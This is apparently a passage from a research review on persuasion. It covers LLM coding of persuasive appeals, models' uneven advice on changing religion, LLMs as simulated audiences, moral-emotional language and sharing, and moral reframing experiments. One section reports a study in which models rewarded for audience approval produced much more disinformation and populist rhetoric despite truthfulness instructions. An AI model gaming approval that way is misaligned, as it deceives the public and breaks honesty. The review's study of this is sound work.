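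Researchers can check a model's labels by comparing its agreement with human coders to the coders' agreement with each other. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had two people label 100 replies for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. The two people's labels had a kappa of 0.66. GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.57 with one person and 0.74 with the other, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement doesn't show that the definition is a good one. In this codebook, appeals to emotion include appeals to the audience's "sense of identification", so anyone who wanted to study identity separately would have to code the replies again.

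### Audits of everyday advice

Poungpeth and colleagues audited ordinary conversations using a codebook of 40 persuasive techniques. Their two human coders reached a kappa of 0.85 when every decision was weighted equally, but 0.60 when every technique was weighted equally. The gap suggests weaker agreement on the rarer techniques, and a sample of 53 replies contains few examples of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash then coded the full set, although it was also one of the five models being audited. Chen and colleagues avoided this overlap by using a coder they were not testing.

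The mix of techniques depended strongly on the subject. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of the models' turns, compared with 19.6% overall. The mix also differed between models. Qwen3 appealed to shared values 3.4 percentage points more often than average, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence. Appeals to shared values are probably the nearest thing in the codebook to identity appeals. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the models mostly did more of what they already did. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% of turns, while invitations to reflect almost disappeared.

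Identity appeals are more likely to appear in advice about religion, because the subject is the user's own membership. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The 14 religious categories, including atheist and agnostic, form 182 ordered pairs, so the models gave 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement).

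A model that treated all faiths alike would respond the same way to someone moving from faith A to faith B as to someone moving from B to A. None of the models did this consistently. On average they favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, encouraging people to join and giving less support for leaving. They were least favourable to Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The odds of encouragement to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and 103% higher for atheists. The odds of encouragement to join were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and 17% lower for atheists.

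The models disagreed more than these averages show. Buddhism's average was close to even because some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it. Claude models tended to discourage any change of faith, while the rest tended to encourage it, and Grok 4.20 had the largest asymmetries. Israelsen and colleagues avoid calling the pattern bias because some religions do not seek converts and leaving some can have serious consequences, and a sensible adviser might mention either fact.

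Six people checked the ratings on 28 answers, four for each point on the scale. They agreed closely with one another, and GPT-5.4 was within one point of their consensus in 88% of comparisons. Its ratings differed most from theirs on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often suggested combining the old faith with the new. The paper reports that GPT-5.4 rated these answers as more encouraging than people did, but its explanation assumes that GPT-5.4 rated them as less encouraging. The direction of the error is therefore unclear.

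One of the researchers also coded the same 28 answers for the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence. Commitment and consistency appeared in 23, authority in 17, social proof in 9 and liking in 7. Unity, Cialdini's term for an appeal to shared identity, appeared in none.

This is weak evidence that models avoid identity appeals. Even in a random sample of 28, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of about 10%, and this sample was not random, because the researchers picked equal numbers of answers from each point on the scale. Only one person coded the answers, so there is no kappa. The count also depends on where the boundaries between categories are drawn. Gemini told a Hindu user that becoming Bahá'í would be an evolution and "not a rejection of your past". The researcher coded this as liking and consistency, but someone looking for identity appeals might well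 have coded it as an identity appeal.

### Models in place of readers

Researchers increasingly have a model play the person being persuaded to estimate cheaply how well messages persuade. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a persuasion benchmark from October, includes instructions for a model to reply as the target and state a final attitude in the seventh round.

Chen and colleagues tested how well models judge whether a message persuades, using ChangeMyView, where posters mark the replies that changed their mind. They paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models then played the original poster and judged each reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their agreement with the human posters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5.

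The models agreed with one another much better, at 0.19 to 0.55. Averaging several models is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, because it doesn't remove errors that they share.

Some of these shared errors involve appeals to emotion and identity. Replies that relied on emotion alone had persuaded 41.67% of the human posters, but the models accepted only 24.34% of these replies on average. When replies combined emotion with an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise, they had persuaded 42.86% of the posters, and the models accepted 49.08%. Frequent use of words like "we" and "our" made no difference to how likely a reply was to persuade human posters, but the models were less likely to accept replies that used many of them (odds ratio 0.90, where 1 would mean no association).

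Only 1.0% of replies, about 60, were purely emotional, so the gap between people and models amounts to roughly ten replies. Replies that relied on credibility alone were even rarer, and people and models hardly differed on them. A further limitation is that the posters had asked for counter-arguments on a debating forum. Still, the finding on credibility is consistent with other work. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), which tested models as targets of persuasion, found that endorsements from authorities and appeals to evidence produced the most lasting changes of stance in a GPT model and a Mistral model. A Llama model changed its stance just as readily when no persuasive tactic was used.

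The results also depend on how researchers word the task. When Chen and colleagues changed a few lines of the prompt to ask the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became harder to persuade. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrong acceptances fell from 37.6% to 8.6% of its judgements and wrong rejections rose from 8.0% to 38.2%.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real people during the conversation as well as at the end. In its framework, PersuasionTrace, participants talk with GPT-5 and rate their belief from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. In one analysis, about half of the people changed their ratings by only 4 points on average. The others changed theirs by 44, mostly early on, and then moved part of the way back. A single rating at the end would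 not have shown this partial reversal.

They then put three simulated targets through similar conversations. The first was an ordinary model told to play a person. The second had the same role plus a description of how beliefs on the topic relate to each other. The third kept an explicit record of its beliefs in a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probabilities. It split each message into separate claims, nudged the related beliefs up or down in response to each claim, and then wrote a reply that fitted the updated beliefs.

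The most telling test used a persuader that only repeated, every turn, that the proposition was true. Both ordinary models shifted more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's real arguments. On a proposition about internet censorship, GPT-5 shifted the plain model by less than one point, while repetition shifted it by 89. The Bayesian target shifted less in response to repetition than to arguments, as it should. The choice of target also changed how the persuaders ranked. The repeating persuader came second of six against the plain model, ahead of four frontier models, and last against the Bayesian target.

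The evidence does not show that the Bayesian target solves the problem. The target scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the other two targets, but the scores came from GPT-5.4, which is itself a language model. The researchers also compared the targets' final beliefs on a single proposition with those of real people who had started from similar positions. The average errors were nearly identical, at 0.143, 0.145 and 0.145. Moore and colleagues treat this comparison as a pilot result.

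The Bayesian target has a more basic limitation for identity appeals. The researchers decided in advance whether each simulated person would respond to logic, emotion or authority, so the person's response to an emotional appeal is an assumption built into the program. They also say that the program does not model trust between people or threats to identity. A patriotic sentence such as "looking after one another is part of being Canadian" could therefore affect a simulated person only as a claim about the topic, and it gives little evidence about blood stocks.

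### Checking a simulated audience against people

Suppose a blood service has forty versions of a notice but can test only five on people. It uses a model to score all forty and keeps the top five. If the model gives too little weight to emotion and marks down the word "we", the national and moral-emotional versions will tend to be dropped before they are tested on people. The service may then conclude that plain facts work best without having tested the alternative. The model might also overrate a version that quotes a bishop or a famous surgeon, because it gives extra weight to credibility.

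Simulated readers could instead overstate the effect of these appeals for some audiences. Chen and colleagues gave their models the poster's opinion but no background. A model told to play a devout Christian might act out a stereotype and respond to any mention of faith. So the evidence gives good reason to expect a default simulated reader to understate the appeals' effect, but it doesn't show whether a simulated member of the matched audience would understate or overstate it.

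Researchers can test a simulator by comparing it with a human experiment that varied the appeal and kept the facts fixed. The experiment's results should be unpublished, because published results may be in the model's training data. Each simulated reader gets the same message as a real participant, together with that person's starting attitude, group membership and identification strength. The researchers then compare the *difference* between versions, since a simulator can be roughly right about every message and still wrong about the effect of the appeal. For example, if a plain notice raises people's willingness to give blood by 6 points and a religious version raises it by 8, a simulator that predicts 9 and 9.5 gets the order right but puts the effect of the appeal at half a point instead of two.

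Two further checks follow from the work of Moore and colleagues. The first is to give the simulator some messages that should have no effect, such as bare repetition of the request, and confirm that its answers don't change. The second is to compare its errors with the errors made when one half of the human sample is used to predict the other. If the two halves differ by a point by chance, a one-point error is as good as can be expected from the simulator.

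Passing the test validates a simulator only for the groups, topics and languages tested. One that predicts how Canadian Christians respond to notices about blood may fail for Indian Hindus, or for Canadian Christians reading about immigration. The human experiment also has to be large enough to detect the appeal's effect, so simulation saves money only when researchers want to try many more wordings of an appeal they have already tested on people.

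## What sharing data show about moral emotion and group hostility

Simulated audiences are a poor substitute for people, but social media platforms record how often real users share each of millions of posts, so researchers can compare the wording of posts that spread with the wording of posts that didn't. Posts with more moral-emotional words tend to spread further, by about 13% per word on average, and posts that mention political opponents spread further still. However, these findings are about sharing rather than persuasion, and almost none come from experiments that randomised the wording.

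### From word counts to a rate ratio

A virality study starts with a collection of posts on some subject. A program counts the listed words in each post, and the researchers note how often people shared it. They then fit a regression, a formula that predicts shares from the word counts and from *controls*, other things that affect sharing, such as how many followers the author has. In simplified form:

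log(expected shares) = a + b × (moral-emotional words) + c × (followers) + …

The number b is the change in the logarithm of expected shares that goes with one more moral-emotional word when everything else in the formula stays the same. Researchers usually report e^b, the *rate ratio*, which is the factor that multiplies expected shares for each extra word. A ratio of 1 means no association, 1.13 means 13% more shares per extra word, and 0.90 means 10% fewer.

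The ratio multiplies with each additional word, so three words at 1.13 give 1.13³ ≈ 1.44. If posts without such words average 100 shares, similar posts with three of them average about 144, but if the starting average is one share, the increase is less than half a share.

### Moral-emotional words on Twitter

*Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, the 2017 study that introduced the term "moral contagion", covers 563,312 tweets on three disputed subjects in American politics. The researchers sorted words into three lists: purely moral words such as "duty", purely emotional words such as "fear", and 159 moral-emotional words such as "hate". They controlled for how many followers the tweet's author had, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet contained a link, picture or video.

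| Subject | Ratio per moral-emotional word | Per purely moral word | Per purely emotional word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Same-sex marriage | 1.17 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Climate change | 1.24 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

Each moral-emotional word went with 20% more retweets on average (a ratio of 1.20). Purely moral words had almost no effect, and purely emotional words mattered for two of the three topics.

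The kind of emotion that spread depended on the subject. Tweets about same-sex marriage were mostly celebratory when the researchers collected them. Each positive moral-emotional word in these tweets was associated with 92% more retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer. On climate change, negative words were associated with 31% more retweets, while positive words had no clear association. The "shameful" version of the blood notice might therefore be shared more in an angry discussion of hospital cuts than among people thanking donors.

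The researchers also estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed, and separately counted retweets from the tweet author's own side and from the other side. The ratio for moral-emotional words was 34% higher on the author's side for climate change and 20% higher for gun control, though the gun control result barely reached significance. The estimate for same-sex marriage was 10% higher, but its interval was so wide that it is almost uninformative. Moral emotion therefore seems to help a message spread mainly among people who already lean the author's way.

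William Brady and Jay Van Bavel, two of the original researchers, later repeated the study with new colleagues. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) committed to their analysis in advance and applied it to 849,266 messages. Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, describes an early version of the work, whose subjects included Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, the death of George Floyd and the dispute over masks in the pandemic. The ratio was 1.15. The association also appeared when GPT-3.5 judged the moral emotion in each message, so it doesn't depend entirely on one word list.

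They then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages. The pooled ratio was 1.13, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 1.20. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists the result as a successful replication of *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*. The interval is for the average across studies, and the ratios for several subjects fall well outside it.

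### Words about the other side

Mentions of political opponents are much more strongly linked to sharing. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. They counted *out-group language*, words that refer to a group the speaker or the audience opposes. In Republicans' posts, they counted the names of Democratic politicians and about ten terms such as "leftist", and in Democrats' posts they counted the Republican equivalents.

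| Kind of word | Change in shares per word |
|---|---|
| Out-group | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| In-group | +5% (not significant) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

At these rates, a post would need more than five moral-emotional words to match one out-group word. The increase in shares associated with out-group words was larger for members of Congress (99%) than for news outlets (41%). Donald Trump's name does not explain this association, because identity terms such as "leftist" and "right-wing" were on their own associated with 91% more shares.

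On Facebook, where users can react to a post as well as share it, each out-group word was associated with 119% more "angry" reactions, and each in-group word with 57% more "love" reactions. Out-group words also predicted more laughing reactions, which is consistent with users mocking the out-group as well as being angry at it.

The paper has "animosity" in its title, but the program counted only mentions of the out-group. One of the most shared posts from liberal news outlets announced in capitals that President Trump had been impeached. It counts as out-group language because it contains his name, although it insults nobody and reports a major event. Readers of political accounts may share such posts because they are political news. That can't be the whole explanation, because names from the poster's own side did not do nearly as well.

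In-group language is the closest match in these data to the national version of the blood notice, but its results are inconsistent. Each in-group word was associated with 37% more shares for conservative news outlets on Facebook and 25% fewer for Democrats in Congress on Twitter. Naming one's party also differs from giving membership as a reason to act. The study therefore offers little guidance on appeals to "being Canadian" and more on messages that name an opponent.

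Another approach is to collect the words that mark divisive posts and see who uses them. Simchon, Brady and Van Bavel (2022), in *Troll and divide*, built a list of 205 words, including "corruption", "terrorists" and "stupid", from tweets that people on only one political side had shared. These words made up 2.37% of the text in tweets from accounts tied to the Russian government and 1.47% in a sample of ordinary American tweets. Posts with more of these words drew more engagement, but only when the author was politically engaged.

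### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, tested whether a correlation in such data means much. They reproduced the 2017 results from the original data, then applied the same word lists to six other collections of tweets. For comparison, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet, a measure that no theory connects with sharing.

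| Collection | Tweets | Ratio per moral-emotional word | Ratio per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.01 |
| After the Brexit vote | 5,660 | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.00 (not significant) |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.89 |

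Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in two of the six collections, and the three letters did so in four. The letter count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words alone in five of the six.

The results also depended on the choice of analysis. When Burton and colleagues added the controls from the 2017 study, the ratio for COVID-19 fell from 1.15 to 1.01, while the ratio for the Mueller report barely changed. They then ran about 40 defensible versions of the analysis on the COVID-19 and Mueller report collections and 28 on #MeToo, varying the controls and leaving out the 10, 100 or 1,000 most shared tweets. Depending on the collection and the version, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing, less sharing or no difference. There is no obvious rule for when to leave out the most shared tweets. A reaction time ten times the average is probably a mistake,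 but a tweet with 100,000 retweets may be the kind of case a study of virality is meant to explain.

Tweet length may explain much of why letter counts predict sharing. Longer tweets tend to contain more of every letter and more words of every kind, so if people share longer tweets more, both letter counts and word counts will predict sharing. The 2017 study did not control for length. Burton and colleagues did in some of their analyses, but they don't offer it as the explanation.

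They also questioned the word lists. In tweets about #MeToo, a tweet that people had judged moral scored higher on the lists than one they had not 83% of the time. In a collection of hateful tweets, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. A weak measure usually makes a real association look smaller, so this criticism alone isn't evidence against moral contagion.

The 2025 replication answers part of this critique. Fixing the analysis in advance stops researchers from picking the version that gives the result they want, and 27 studies are much less vulnerable to chance than three. But if longer or angrier news stories produce both more moral words and more sharing, averaging won't remove the bias, because it will be present in all 27 studies. Burton and colleagues similarly argued that registering a plan in advance commits researchers to one analysis without showing that it is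 the right one.

A second reply, *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model instead of word lists. It is a report on work in progress and covers the three subjects from 2017 and Burton's six collections. When GPT-4.1-nano scored the tweets, moral content predicted more sharing in seven of the nine datasets, with ratios as high as 3.73. For #MeToo, the ratio rose from 0.91 with the word lists to 1.92 with the model.

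These larger numbers are hard to interpret. They appear to be ratios for moral content in general, and the effect of a model's classification of a tweet is probably not on the same scale as the effect of one extra word. The dictionary figures that Cheng and colleagues set beside them also seem to mix two measures, since the #MeToo figure matches Burton's ratio for moral-emotional words and the gun control figure matches the 2017 ratio for purely moral words. GPT-4.1-nano was also not much better than the dictionaries at identifying moral tweets, agreeing with human labels 72% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for the dictionaries.

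Moral-emotional words are associated with more sharing on average, but it is not yet known whether changing the words would change how much people share. Burton and colleagues accept that moral contagion may exist and recommend controlled experiments to find out.

### Subjects on which the effect reverses

In *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, Li, Wang and Cao (2025) reported a result similar to the #MeToo one, which had looked like an exception. They studied 189,872 posts about 105 events on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They measured moral-emotional words per 100 characters, so their ratios can be compared with each other but not with the American ones.

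The ratio was 1.34 for misconduct by front-line officials such as police officers, 1.04 for disputes over education policy, and 0.84 for gender-based violence, where posts with more moral-emotional language got fewer reposts. The small effect for education came mostly from people who posted often. The ratio was about 0.97 among people with a single post.

To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues argue that moral emotion spreads more when the public can hold a particular person responsible than when the fault lies with rules and institutions. This fits the first two subjects but not gender-based violence, which they class as a mixture of personal and structural blame. It should therefore have fallen between the other two, but it came last. With only three subjects, the differences could also come from China's content moderation, which the researchers expect to be stricter where a complaint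 might lead to collective action, or from something particular to the 17 events about gender-based violence.

Ordinary users' posts about officials got many more reposts when they used moral-emotional language. Verified accounts' posts showed no visible difference, perhaps because readers expect a neutral tone from institutions. A hospital that copies the angry style of a popular private account may therefore gain nothing from it.

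### Hateful replies

Moral language can also attract hostile replies. *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2022) uses 691,234 tweets that American politicians, television journalists and activists posted in 2021, and about 35.5 million replies to them. A trained classifier labelled each reply as hateful or not.

Each moral-emotional word in the original tweet was associated with 9% higher odds of a hateful reply for politicians, 14% for journalists and 21% for activists. Purely moral words had similar associations, between 11% and 16%. Purely emotional words had almost none, which suggests that heated language in general does not attract hate.

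On average, only 3.26% of the replies to a politician's tweet were hateful. Odds 9% higher would bring that to about 3.6%, or one more hateful reply in every 300 or so. This adds up for someone who gets thousands of replies a day, but most replies are not hateful however the tweet is worded.

The result holds up under the test that cast doubt on moral contagion. Solovev and Pröllochs counted the letters X, Y and Z in the same tweets and found effects close to zero. Their analysis controlled for word count, so the near-zero effects fit the idea that the letters' earlier success was due to tweet length. They also controlled for differences between authors, so the result isn't just due to abrasive people using moral words and attracting abuse.

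The listed controls don't include the subject of the tweet, which could affect both its moral language and the replies it gets. A politician who writes about abortion will probably use more moral words than one who writes about road repairs, and would get more hateful replies even if the wording were neutral. The classifier is also only 70% accurate when hateful and harmless replies count equally.

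### Why a share is not a changed mind

Suppose a blood service's plain post reaches 10,000 people, 4,000 of whom have never given blood, and persuades 2% of those 4,000 to book an appointment. The service gets 80 new donors. A version with three moral-emotional words, including "shameful", gets 44% more shares and reaches 14,400 people. If the extra 4,400 are all regular donors, the service still gets 80 new donors. If "shameful" also puts off half of the newcomers who would have booked, the service gets only 40 new donors, even though the post looks more successful by its share count.

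The example is invented, but research on why people share makes it plausible. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) explains the spread of moralised posts by motivation, attention and design. In Li and colleagues' summary, people share such posts partly to reinforce their group identity, the posts attract attention, and features such as likes and ranking algorithms amplify both tendencies. Posts can spread this way without changing anyone's mind.

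Experimental evidence supports the part about attention. In a laboratory study that its researchers describe in Scientific American, people watched a rapid stream of made-up tweets whose hashtags were moral, emotional, moral-emotional or neutral words. The first three kinds, such as "mercy", "weep" and "honor", captured more attention than neutral words such as "maze". Because the researchers chose the words, the subject of a real dispute could not have caused the difference. But attention comes before both sharing and persuasion, and the experiment can't show which of them it leads to.

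Wording can also affect whether people share a message without changing their opinion. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which liberals were less willing to share a cause they agreed with when the message relied on values usually associated with conservatives. A campaign that counted shares would have concluded that the message was failing to convince them, when they may only have disliked how it would look on their page.

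This matters for chatbots because a private conversation has no audience. People probably share some partisan posts to display loyalty, and they have little reason to do that in a private chat. An appeal that spreads well in public could therefore fail to persuade in a chat, and people might be persuaded in private by one they would be embarrassed to post. The 2017 researchers said the next step was to test how exposure to moral-emotional language affects attitudes and behaviour.

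### Models rewarded for an audience's approval

A language model can write posts, and its developer can train it on its audience's response. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to compete for simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

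Populist rhetoric usually sets ordinary people against an elite, so it is close to the out-group language that Rathje and colleagues counted. But the experiment's audience was language models, not voters, so it is better evidence of what models learn to write when rewarded for approval than of what real voters like. The outcome that developers reward seems to matter. When Hackenburg and colleagues instead selected replies for their predicted effect on attitudes, some models made slightly more factual claims.

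The sharing studies mainly suggest what a persuasion test should count. The test should count out-group language separately from identity appeals. "Canadians look after one another" and "the other party let patients down" both invoke a group, but the sharing results for these two kinds of language were very different.

Willingness to share is worth recording as a second outcome. Researchers can ask about it after the attitude question, so that it doesn't influence the attitude answer, and report it separately for people who already agreed with the message and people who didn't. If a moral-emotional version makes only those who already agreed more willing to share, and doesn't change the attitudes of the others, it may help the message spread without persuading anyone new.

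Hostility is also a harm to measure. Reliably detecting a rise in hateful replies from 3.3% to 3.6% would take about 60,000 replies to each version of a message. Asking participants to rate how warmly they feel towards the other group, from 0 to 100, gives a usable measure from far fewer people and also picks up hostility that they would never put in writing.

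## Arguments rewritten in the audience's moral terms

When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to argue from the listener's moral values, the models were less persuasive than when given no particular strategy. Earlier experiments with human-written messages had suggested the opposite. In one, reading a patriotic case for same-sex marriage raised conservatives' support for it by more than most AI conversations change people's views. But the reframed messages in these experiments also made different factual claims from the usual messages, and a study that kept most of the text the same found no clear effect.

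### How to reframe an argument

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the moral values of an audience that tends to oppose it. The writer works out those values by asking the audience or by guessing from its politics.

*Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) lists a set of six studies from 2015 among the evidence that moral reframing works. One of them tested arguments for same-sex marriage. Supporters usually argue from fairness, saying that all citizens deserve equal treatment. American conservatives tend to care more than liberals about loyalty, authority and purity, so the researchers wrote one article based on fairness and another arguing that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans. Each article was about 280 words long and used words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, such as "patriotic" and "community". Pilot readers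 confirmed that each article conveyed the intended value.

The loyalty article describes the couples as good Americans, which is close to an identity appeal, but an identity appeal would present readers' own American identity as a reason to support the couples.

People seldom reframe arguments unprompted. In the first of the six studies, 93 liberals wrote arguments to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage. Only 9% appealed to a conservative value, and 34% contradicted one, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. When 84 conservatives wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language of the United States, 8% appealed to a liberal value. But when the researchers showed other participants a usual article and a reframed one, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives thought the reframed one would persuade opponents more.

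### Effects in the original experiments

The other four studies tested whether reframing works. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5, so one step on that scale equals 25 points in the table.

| Position | Participants | Reframed value | Audience | Compared with | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Affordable Care Act | 258 | Purity | Conservatives | Fairness article | +9.5 (1 to 18) |
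| Keep military spending high | 306 | Fairness | Liberals | Loyalty and authority article | +13 (4.5 to 21.5) |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 261 | Loyalty | Conservatives | Fairness article | +14.5 (4.5 to 24.5) |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 261 | Loyalty | Conservatives | Article on skiing | +13 (0.5 to 25.5) |
| Make English the official language | 278 | Fairness | Liberals | Article on neckties | +10.5 (2 to 19) |

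The comparisons with skiing and neckties matter most because they show that the reframed article itself raised support. In the other comparisons, the difference might have arisen because the usual article made opponents less supportive. That didn't happen with same-sex marriage, where conservatives who read the fairness article were no more opposed than those who read about skiing.

These effects are large for one short article. For comparison, a single message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But the intervals in the table are wide, and statistically significant estimates from small studies tend to be larger than the true effect.

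The researchers estimated the effect on "conservatives" for someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, and the samples leaned liberal. In the health care experiment, that person would score about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. The results are therefore better evidence about people slightly right of centre than about committed conservatives.

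Reframing also seems to work against a candidate. Ten weeks before the 2016 election, Voelkel and Feinberg showed each of 397 Americans one of two messages attacking Donald Trump (*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, 2018). One accused him of disloyalty, saying he had dodged the draft during the Vietnam War. The other accused him of treating Muslims unfairly. Conservatives who read the loyalty message put their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100, against 75 for those who read the fairness message, and felt 14 points colder towards him. Moderates and liberals showed no significant difference.

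A second experiment, with 392 people, tested messages against Hillary Clinton. Liberals supported her less after a fairness-based message about her paid speeches to Wall Street banks than after one about disloyalty to the country.

The Trump result comes from only 85 conservatives, and the 19-point gap has an interval from 6 to 32. Without a neutral group, we cannot tell whether the loyalty message lowered support or the fairness message raised it. Voelkel and Feinberg asked about ideology only at the end, when the message might already have affected whether people called themselves conservative.

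### Values and facts change together

The two attacks on Trump differed in their facts and images as well as their values. One covered his draft-dodging and showed him beside American soldiers, while the other covered his statements on Muslims and showed him beside Muslims demonstrating against terrorism. A conservative might consider draft-dodging more damaging for reasons that have little to do with loyalty, or might not have heard about it before.

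The 2015 articles have the same problem, although the researchers matched them for length and style. The fairness article on health care called coverage a human right. The purity article argued that more uninsured people meant more infected and diseased Americans, which also gives readers a practical reason to want their neighbours insured.

The military experiment shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. The fairness article argued that the armed forces help disadvantaged people escape poverty. After reading it, liberals agreed more strongly that the military reduces inequality, by about 16 points, and this belief statistically accounted for their greater support for military spending. The researchers concluded that the article worked by making the policy fit liberal values. But the result would be the same if liberals had always cared about inequality and the article had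 given them new information about the military.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because rewriting an argument to appeal to a different value usually means giving different reasons. For example, the claim that links military spending to fairness is different from the one that links it to national unity. Researchers can keep the facts fixed only by adding moral language to a shared text, as in the blood notices, and that tests a weaker form of reframing.

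Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, came closest to such a test. All participants read the same few sentences saying that protecting nature is important and that recycling and driving less make a big difference. Three of the four groups also read an appeal to loyalty, authority or purity, such as protecting nature "as a sign of loyalty to our country". The researchers kept these three versions similar in length, tone and structure, and registered their plan in advance. The control group read only the shared text, so its version was shorter.

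Among 705 American adults, none of the appeals significantly narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in how likely they said they were to do things like recycle and compost. The appeals also did not affect the gap in who asked for more information.

The experiment can't show whether the loyalty message was useless or almost closed the gap between conservatives and liberals. In the control group, a clearly conservative person (6 on a seven-point scale) scored about 10 points lower on these intentions than a clearly liberal one (2 on the scale), after conversion to 0–100. The interval for the message's effect runs from widening that gap by about 5 points to narrowing it by about 9. Only 30% of participants were conservative, or roughly 54 per group. Kim and colleagues add that the control text might itself have appealed to belonging with the phrase "the places we live in".

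Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla wrote a liberal and a conservative environmental message that were almost identical in content and length. They tested whether 249 liberals would be willing to send the conservative version to conservatives, and 73% were. A pair like this would also suit a persuasion experiment well.

### Mixed results and wrong guesses

Other researchers have also failed to find the effect, or found it only in part. Kim and colleagues mention that Crawford tried to repeat an earlier environmental experiment, in unpublished work, and didn't reproduce its main results. They also describe a study by Hurst and Stern in which a reframed message raised conservatives' support for moving away from fossil fuels but had little effect on their intentions to act. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla cite work by Day and colleagues in which reframing worked with conservative values but not with liberal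 ones. They also cite an experiment by Kaplan and colleagues that did find an effect. In that experiment, reframed videos weakened conservatives' beliefs against wearing masks, and the change lasted at least a week.

Defenders of the technique reply that some of the failures may be due to poor writing, because a message works only if it stirs the right moral emotions and sounds right to its audience. This is plausible, but researchers would have to judge the writing before they see the results. Otherwise they could explain away any failure by calling the message badly written.

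A better-supported explanation is that writers often misjudge the audience's values. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people, in which most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care. Climate messages that matched a person's own top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern and support for policies, across the political spectrum. Messages that assumed the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives. An appeal to purity aimed at conservatives in general would therefore miss many of them, and asking people what they value is more reliable than inferring it from their political affiliation.

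*Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (2022), by Joshua Kalla, Adam Levine and David Broockman, reports a field experiment on abortion in which 52 canvassers listened for the moral values that voters expressed and fitted their appeals to those values. The canvassers represented Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which provides abortions and campaigns for abortion rights. According to KFF Health News, the group had been holding long, non-judgmental conversations of this kind in Maine since 2015.

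The conversations had large effects on the 1,034 voters' interest in taking action, but the researchers found only "some evidence" of changed views on policy. An earlier study of long conversations about abortion had found no effect on attitudes. This contrast suggests that the tailoring helped, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

### What pooled studies add

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, a meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, pooled 702 experimental tests of messages matched to what motivates people, which includes moral values but is broader. An earlier stage of the project, with 604 studies, found an average correlation of about 0.20 between matching and attitudes, intentions or behaviour, which would mean that matching accounts for about 4% of the variation in those outcomes. The effects were larger than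 those found when messages were matched to characteristics less closely tied to motivation.

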